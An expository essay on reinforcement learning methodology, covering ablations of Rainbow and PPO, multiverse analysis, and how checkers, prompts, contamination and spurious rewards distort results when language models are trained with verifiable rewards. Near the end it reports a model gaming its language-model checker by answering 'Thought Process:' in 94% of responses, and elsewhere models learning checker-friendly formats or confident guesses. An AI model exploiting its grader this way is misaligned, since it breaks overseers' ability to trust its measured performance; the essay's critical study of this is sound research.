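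### Rainbow's six components

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), which contains the field's best-known removal ablation, combined six improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time on 57 Atari games. The two clearly important improvements were replaying informative moves more often and learning from several steps of real rewards at once. The full agent beat the versions missing either one on 53 of the 57 games.

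Double Q-learning, which corrects overestimated returns, probably overlaps with another component of Rainbow. In published results, DQN's median score was 79% of the human level without double Q-learning and 117% with it. Yet removing it from Rainbow hardly changed the median. Hessel and colleagues suggest that another component already countered overestimation. That component predicts a range of possible returns that stops at 10, and the true returns were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate them. They add that double Q-learning might matter more if the range were wider.

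In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) added each component alone to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow, using four small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. They agreed that the full combination made the best overall agent. But predicting a range of returns, which had helped on full-size Atari, could hurt when added alone to DQN, as on Acrobot, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, as on Mountain Car.

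An ablation can only assign credit to the components it varies, and they also found a large effect outside the list of six. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. Switching to squared error improved DQN a lot on all the small tasks and sometimes made it outperform the full Rainbow.

### How much of PPO's advantage came from its code?

PPO was designed as a simpler replacement for TRPO, and researchers generally credited its success to a technique called clipping. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new and old policies, and clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine further details in PPO's standard code that its paper barely described or left out. They didn't have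 enough computing power to test all 512 combinations, so they varied four:

- clipping the changes in the agent's estimates of future reward (value clipping);
- dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread;
- a special way of setting the network's initial weights;
- gradually lowering the learning rate.

The study trained PPO with all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and searching for the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate all had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three.

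This design also uses runs efficiently. Each detail is on in 40 of the 80 final runs and off in the other 40, so its estimated average effect has a standard error of 0.22*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Dividing the same 80 runs equally among the full algorithm and four versions that each remove one detail would give a standard error of 0.35*s* and would not measure interactions between details.

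Next, they grouped PPO's details into one package and tested PPO and TRPO with and without it, training at least 80 agents for each score. The last two rows of the table, calculated from those scores, show the package's share of standard PPO's lead over standard TRPO.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details (standard) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
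| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details (standard) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO's lead, standard versions | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Share explained by adding the details to TRPO | 52% | 90% | 202% |
| Share explained by removing them from PPO | 111% | 79% | 60% |

A share above 100% means PPO would have trailed TRPO without the advantage from its details. The shares depend heavily on the direction of the test, but all exceed 50%. Averaged over the two directions, they are 81% on Walker2d, 84% on Hopper and 131% on Humanoid. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the details account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

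They also claim that the core algorithm has no significant effect, which goes too far. On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO when neither uses the details but loses when both do, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison. Tuning may explain part of the reversal, because they searched over versions of the details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard ones.

They also tested PPO without clipping but with a tuned choice of implementation details. It scored about the same as standard PPO on Humanoid (831) and slightly lower on Hopper (2,371), but well below it on Walker2d (2,867 compared with 3,292). Clipping therefore seems unnecessary on some tasks, but these results don't show that it is useless.

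Besides comparing scores, Engstrom and colleagues checked whether clipping kept the ratios between the new and old policies' action probabilities within the set limit. The two policies are identical at the start of each update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large first step can therefore push ratios past the limit. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded it. A broader measure of how far the policy moved stayed within bounds, but it changed differently over training with and without the implementation details. The details therefore affected how PPO learns as well as how well it scores.

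### Fifty choices and 250,000 agents

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to more than 50 choices. They built one program that could reproduce PPO and many related algorithms, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

The study sorted the choices into eight groups whose members seemed likely to interact, and included the learning rate in every group. Each experiment drew the choices in one group at random and kept the rest at settings known to work. Varying one choice at a time would have missed interactions, such as that between the learning rate and the amount of data in each update. Setting every choice at random would have produced agents that barely learn, because a single bad setting can ruin a run. For the group on PPO's objective and its alternatives, the study drew 2,000 configurations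 for each of five robots and trained each configuration with three seeds, for a total of 30,000 agents.

To judge an option, they took all the configurations that used it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This is roughly what a user could expect after choosing that option and trying about 20 random settings of the others in the group. It gives every option a similar tuning budget, which an ordinary ablation rarely does.

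Some of the largest effects came from details that papers seldom mention. Performance on Humanoid rose by 66% when the policy network's last layer started with much smaller weights, so that the agent began with nearly the same small random actions in every state. Rescaling the agent's observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. PPO's objective did best on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. Value clipping, which is part of PPO's standard code, hurt performance at every setting tested.

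Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the agent's estimates of future reward significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, but Engstrom and colleagues had found that a similar rescaling helped there. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the reason may be value clipping, which they had switched off for this test. If so, both results are correct for their own background settings, but neither shows the effect of rescaling in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues' grouping of choices can also miss interactions between choices in different groups.

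### What makes an ablation transparent?

Ablations have become more common, but many papers have not included one. In their survey of multi-agent research, Gorsane and colleagues found that very few early papers included an ablation and that roughly 40% of papers from 2021 still had none. Jordan and colleagues found ablations in 73 of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022.

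An ablation is more trustworthy if it uses the same tasks as the main result. *Beyond The Rainbow* tested its components on the five Atari-5 games because running every version on the full suite would have taken too much compute. Atari-5 scores are poor predictors of performance on hard exploration games, so a component that helps mainly on those games could look useless. An author who picks the ablation tasks after seeing the main results can also choose the ones where a favored component happens to help most.

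Researchers should retune the algorithm after removing a component. Suppose the full algorithm scores 0.80 at the learning rate chosen for it. Without reward scaling, it scores 0.50 at that rate but 0.75 at a lower one. Reward scaling therefore adds 0.05, but an ablation without retuning would show a gain of 0.30. Skipping the retuning tends to exaggerate a component's value because the researcher chose the settings with the component in place. Hessel and colleagues used one learning rate for Rainbow and all its reduced versions, which may have inflated some components' measured contributions.

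The paper also needs to report the results for every version it tested. If an algorithm has six useless components and each version gets five runs on a task, the removal that looks most damaging will still appear to lower the score by about 0.57*s* on average, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. An author who reports only that removal will seem to have found an important component.

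Without a measure of uncertainty, readers can't tell such a row from a real effect. With four runs per version, the 95% interval around a drop on one task extends about 1.4*s* either way. Measuring an interaction with the same precision takes twice as many runs per version, because it combines four averages instead of two.

Null results belong in the table as well. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined the best design choices it had found into one agent, then returned them one by one to their baseline settings. In one of its two experiments, the reduced versions did about as well as the full agent or better. The paper suggests that only some of the choices produced the gain, or that they interacted in unexpected ways. Without those rows, other teams might have copied components they didn't need. But a wide interval around zero only means that the experiment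 couldn't detect an effect. Removing a component might also cause no loss because another one compensates for it. *Beyond The Rainbow* shows why authors should also report the effect of adding components. Removing its larger image network had by far the biggest effect, but adding only that network to Rainbow gave an IQM of 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the full agent.

### Running every defensible combination

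Ablations vary the parts of an algorithm. Researchers can also vary their own decisions about an experiment, running every defensible combination and showing how much the result changes. Steegen et al. (2016) called this a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a psychology study that reported that the link between women's fertility and religiosity depended on whether they were in a relationship (*p* = 0.012).

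They listed five decisions about preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. The options made 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Seven of the 120 (6%) gave a significant result, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce on average.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a similar method with a formal test. The researcher lists all the justified and non-redundant analyses, plots their results to show which decisions matter, and then tests all the results jointly. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applied this to three findings from two papers. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

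A multiverse analysis complements pre-registration, which often commits a researcher to one set of analysis choices. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameter choices.

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, so Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, sampled the combinations and fitted a statistical model to predict the rest. One of their case studies was a dispute about two methods of training an image classifier, Adam and the simpler SGD. They tested 96 combinations of the learning rate and Adam's stability constant, ε. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better at very low ones. The learning rate explained almost all the variation in SGD's lead, and ε explained almost none. However, each comparison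 used the same learning rate for both methods, which may need different ones. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice between Adam and SGD may matter little if the learning rate is suitable.

In reinforcement learning, the amount of computation needed depends on which choices researchers vary. They can vary the metric, the normalisation, the treatment of failed runs or the selection of tasks with almost no extra computation by reusing saved scores, as Nießl and colleagues did.

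Testing choices that affect training takes far more computation. Five such choices with three options each make 243 combinations, and running two algorithms ten times each on every combination takes 4,860 runs. At five days per run, Obando-Ceron and Castro's estimate for one full-size Atari game, this would take one graphics processor about 67 years. Their small control tasks took less than two hours each on an ordinary processor, so 100 processors could finish the same number of runs in about four days.

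Sampling combinations at random makes larger tasks more practical. Testing 20 of the 243 combinations would take 400 runs. If algorithm A won in 15 of the 20, the 95% interval for its share of wins over all 243 would run from about 51% to 91%. That is too wide to show how dominant A is, but it would rule out A winning in only a few lucky configurations.

A multiverse can also mislead, because the researcher decides which options to include. Adding many options that suit one algorithm raises its share of wins, just as reweighting a task family does. Short et al. (2026) note that researchers can often defend their choices but seldom have a strong theoretical reason for them. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. Researchers have begun using AI to generate the alternatives. This makes long lists easier to produce, but people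 still have to judge which options are reasonable.

### Testing how an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less effort on rankings and more on "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. A benchmark can show which algorithm did well, but not why. Reliable rankings also need many seeds, whereas researchers can usually find an informative question to test with the computing power they have. In their survey of the 2022 conference, 131 of the 144 papers (91%) compared performance on benchmarks, and only 51 (35%) contained a scientific test.

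Their own examples concern exploration. An agent moves through four connected rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points and ten steps away, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps away. One method gives the agent a bonus of β/√*n* for an action it has taken *n* times in the same place. The other starts episodes in places the agent has rarely visited. They ran each method 100 times under various conditions and tested three hypotheses:

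- A larger bonus makes the agent's behavior more varied. It did, especially early in training. With a small β the agent tended to settle for the nearby goal, and with β = 5 it practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded.
- Starting in rarely visited places makes the agent spend more time far from the usual start. It did so at both bonus sizes and at every level of randomness they tried.
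- Exploration improves the agent's policy everywhere, not just along its usual route. Both methods helped, and varied starting places helped more, but no agent's policy came close to the best possible across all the rooms.

A benchmark that used a single value of β could have ranked either method first, and it would not have shown that the result depended on β. The tests explain this dependence and suggest looking next for a way to set β that works for rewards of any size. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements of PPO's ratios are a scientific test in the same sense, because they checked whether clipping limited the ratios as intended rather than whether it raised the score.

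In a scientific test, the researcher still chooses the rooms, the values of β and what to measure, and could keep changing them until the results support the hypothesis. But the claims are usually narrower, so fewer of these choices can overturn them, and the experiments are small enough for a skeptic to repeat with different rooms.

Performance benchmarks remain necessary because a mechanism can work as intended without being useful elsewhere. Novelty bonuses make an agent explore more in four small rooms, but Taïga and colleagues found that they brought no general improvement across 60 Atari games. Experiments in the rooms alone could not have shown this. Engineers choosing an algorithm also need to know how well it performs, even if nobody can yet explain why. Patterson and colleagues value both scientific studies and demonstrations of impressive systems, and object only to confusing the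 two.

Jordan and colleagues would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. A researcher would first establish how a method works, then run it on larger tasks and report where it succeeds and fails. This check can use fewer runs than a ranking because the claim that a method still works at scale is weaker than the claim that it beats every competitor.

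## Do the same choices tilt results when reinforcement learning trains language models?

Many researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. They still choose the tasks, settings and baseline, as in experiments with Atari games. Some choices are new, because a language model has already learned a great deal before this training starts.

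Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its most common algorithm, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Run a checker, which finds the final answer in each response and compares it with the answer key. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. Calculate each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
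4. Make the words in responses with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely, with clipping like PPO's.

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

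The experimenter configures at least the following:

- the base model, which is the language model before RLVR;
- the training problems, and how hard they are for that model;
- the prompt format, meaning the instructions and markers around each problem;
- the answer parser, which is the part of the checker that finds and tidies up the final answer;
- the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word;
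- the maximum response length, beyond which the software cuts the response off;
- the test sets;
- the number of responses sampled per problem, in training and in testing.

The checker that compares a model's answers with the key can tilt results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one audit it cites, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of them mathematically identical to the key. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems but the checker recognises only 80% of its correct answers, so it scores 56%. If training teaches the model nothing except a format that the checker always accepts, its score rises by 14 points.

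### How noisy is a 30-question test?

A popular test is AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers half of all such questions correctly, its score on 30 of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

Part of this error comes from randomness in the model's responses and part from which questions happen to be on the test. Repeating the test reduces only the first part. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, ten times on AIME 2024. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total error of 8.3 points for one run, which leaves about 6.7 points for the choice of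 questions. Averaging ten runs cuts the error from random responses to 1.5 points, but the 6.7 points remain. When two models take the same test, some of the error from the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between them.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much evaluation settings changed the scores of up to nine models. Changing only the seed could move a score on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature could move average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, another setting for the randomness of word choice, could move them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed one AIME score by up to 8 points. They say switching between two evaluation programs changes scores by 1 to 2 points, but their table shows one model scoring 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

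### Which gains survived a re-test?

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models with the same software and hardware, using ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table gives some of the average scores in percent, and the first model in each group is the one the others started from.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
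| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

Gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests had been reported for the Open-RS models, but the re-test found no significant improvement. It did confirm DeepScaleR's gains. LIMR and Oat-Zero clearly improved on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 but not on AIME 2025, a pattern that Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Open Reasoner Zero improved on all the tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues say it also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on every test, but their table shows it behind on Minerva, one of the six.

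Some of their conclusions are harsher than is justified. They point out that the gains over R1-Distill-1.5B lie within the range of that model's single-run scores. This is a good warning about papers that report one run, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. FastCuRL leads by 7.6 points (3.7 standard errors) on AIME 2024 and by 4.7 points (2.3 standard errors) on AIME 2025.

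Those standard errors cover only the randomness of testing. Each row of the table is a single trained model, so the standard errors cannot show whether the method would work as well if someone used it to train another model.

The re-test also found larger and more consistent gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. But those solutions came from larger models, so the comparison does not give the two kinds of training equal resources.

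### Rewarding a model at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the gain from RLVR depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular base model from Alibaba, separately with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
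| Correct answer | matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | matching a wrong answer the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A researcher could have invented a useless reward, tested it on this model and published a gain of over 20 points. The same random and incorrect rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

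Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its responses. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of responses with code to around 90% or more, though with correct rewards the share later fell. Making the model begin its response with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

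It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a model's habits, since random advantages average out to zero. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues propose clipping as the explanation. Clipping limits how much each update can raise a word's probability, usually to a relative increase of 20%. A word with a probability of 50% reaches that limit at 60%, but a word at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Updates therefore tend to favor what the model already does most. In their main test, random rewards raised the score with clipping but not without it.

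Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. The learning algorithm can therefore partly explain a surprising result about rewards.

### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated how good the base model was. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the model trained with the format reward scores slightly below the untrained model.

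This calculation takes the starting score from one evaluation and the final score from another, much like comparing Meta-World results from two reward versions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points both before and after training. The critics agreed that someone should re-test every model the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available.

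Shao and colleagues' follow-up supports the critics' main concern. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Comparing a model whose format was tuned through RLVR with a base model given a poor prompt repeats the mistake of comparing SimPLe with a badly tuned Rainbow.

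The number of samples can change the comparison too. Some papers report pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) found that base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 in 1,024 attempts, and concluded that RLVR mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. But a problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 99% chance of counting as solved in 1,024, so a real gain in reliability may not show up in the score. Guessing can also raise the score, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

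*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that training can turn blank responses into confident guesses. This raises accuracy on any test that does not penalise wrong answers.

### Were the test problems in the training data?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the success of random rewards: Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

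Wu and colleagues tested random rewards without memorised answers by training on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, rather than from Qwen's mathematical ability.

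Wu and colleagues have strong evidence for contamination, but their arithmetic experiment did more than introduce new problems. It also replaced contest problems with long calculations, and exact answers were so rare that they had to reward closeness to the right number. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because it consists of contest problems newer than the models. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, or roughly one question out of 30 at most. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers.

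Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either contamination or clipping explains why random rewards can raise scores. When they repeated the random-reward experiment several times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of Shao and colleagues' main result. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. Random rewards also raised a distilled Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6%, although its training later collapsed without clipping. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test did not gain as much.

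The smaller model's result suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. The Llama result does not show that a model can gain without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of it. The Llama model's starting score is also suspiciously low. R1-Distill-1.5B, a much smaller model from the same series, scored 84.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, which allowed responses four times as long. The Llama model may have gained partly by learning to finish within the length limit.

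Chen and colleagues propose that strong models gain because random rewards do them less damage. If *c* of *G* responses are correct, the average damage is *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*, which is 4 when 8 of 16 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this equals the total signal that correct rewards would have given those responses, so random rewards remove all of that signal on average, whatever the model's strength. The formula can help explain why strong models suffer less from noise, but not why they improve.

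Work from October 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards and found that the outcome depended on the version and the input. Even when the "problems" were strings of random words and symbols, adding an ordinary mathematics instruction sharply changed the result. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

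### Which problems count as unlearnable?

Researchers also choose which problems to train on, and many methods sort problems by how often the model solves them. In 2026, Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao reported that a model occasionally solves some hard problems but hardly improves on them with training, and they called these problems "unlearnable". In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues tested how reliably such problems can be identified. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time.

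With only eight samples, a problem is labeled hard only if all eight responses are wrong. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being labeled hard, and one that it solves 20% of the time still has a 17% chance. Two sets of labels for the same model will therefore disagree. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement as the number of problems labeled hard in both sets divided by the number labeled hard in either.

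| Samples per problem | Agreement between two sets of labels |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The figures come from a statistical model, and the last two are extrapolated beyond the data Chakma and colleagues used to fit it. To test the model, they recorded its predictions for 40 and 64 samples before collecting those samples, and both results fell within the predicted ranges.

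The rule for combining the five training runs mattered more than the choice of run. From the same 292 hard problems, the original rule removed any problem that earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74 unlearnable problems. Removing only those that earned no reward in all five runs left 228, and using a single run left between 145 and 150. A problem with a 40% chance of earning no reward in each run has an 8% chance of staying on the list under the original rule (0.6⁵) and a 99% chance under the alternative (1 − 0.4⁵). Each added run makes the original rule stricter, so the list does not stabilize with more data.

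The model did learn the original unlearnable problems more slowly. Average reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 on learnable ones, so "slow to learn" would be a better name. As part of the evidence for its proposed cause, the original study had found that unlearnable problems push the model in less consistent directions than easy ones do. This evidence was weaker than it looked because the estimates rest on correct responses, which are scarcer for hard problems. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of correct responses, the ratio between the two groups fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

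Unreliable labels do not necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues compared two labelling rules that removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting accuracies were less than one point apart, though the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. It also used one small model and shorter responses than the original study.

### What carries over from games and robots?

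Most of these problems have a close relative in earlier benchmarks, and often the same remedy.

| Problem with language models | Earlier relative | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt or temperature for the base model | Rainbow's unsuitable settings on Atari 100k | Tune the base model's evaluation as carefully as the trained model's |
| Different checkers | Different reward versions in Meta-World | Report the checker's version and settings, and re-score all models with one checker |
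| Memorised test problems | Memorised action sequences on Atari | Write or generate problems after the base model's release |
| Results from a single model family | Results from a single configuration | Repeat the experiment on other families |
| Hard problems chosen from a few samples | Tasks chosen after seeing scores | Fix the rule beforehand and label with fresh samples |

The base model is the main new choice. An Atari agent usually starts with random weights, so a second team can repeat all of its training. Few teams can afford to do that for a language model, and its training data are often not public, though OLMo's are. Drawing test problems at random prevents cherry-picking in a grid world, but it does not help if the language model has already seen all of the problems.

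Studies still rarely use several base models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. The 2025 findings about which methods work therefore apply to small, open models of that period and may not hold for larger or newer ones. The arithmetic of a 30-question test is the same for any model, but AIME 2025 was a clean test only for models trained before it appeared.

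Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, because the model can learn to exploit them. In one study they cite, 94% of a model's responses became the words "Thought Process:", which its checker, another language model, tended to accept. Publishing the responses, as with rollout cards, lets others re-score them. Registering the prompt and temperature in advance, as Vaccaro suggests for behavioral experiments on language models, would stop researchers from choosing them based on the results.

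They also recommend random rewards and format rewards as baselines, which serve the same purpose as the blind agents in StarCraft. If a new reward raises a model's score by 22 points and a random reward raises it by 21, the new reward deserves credit for at most one point.
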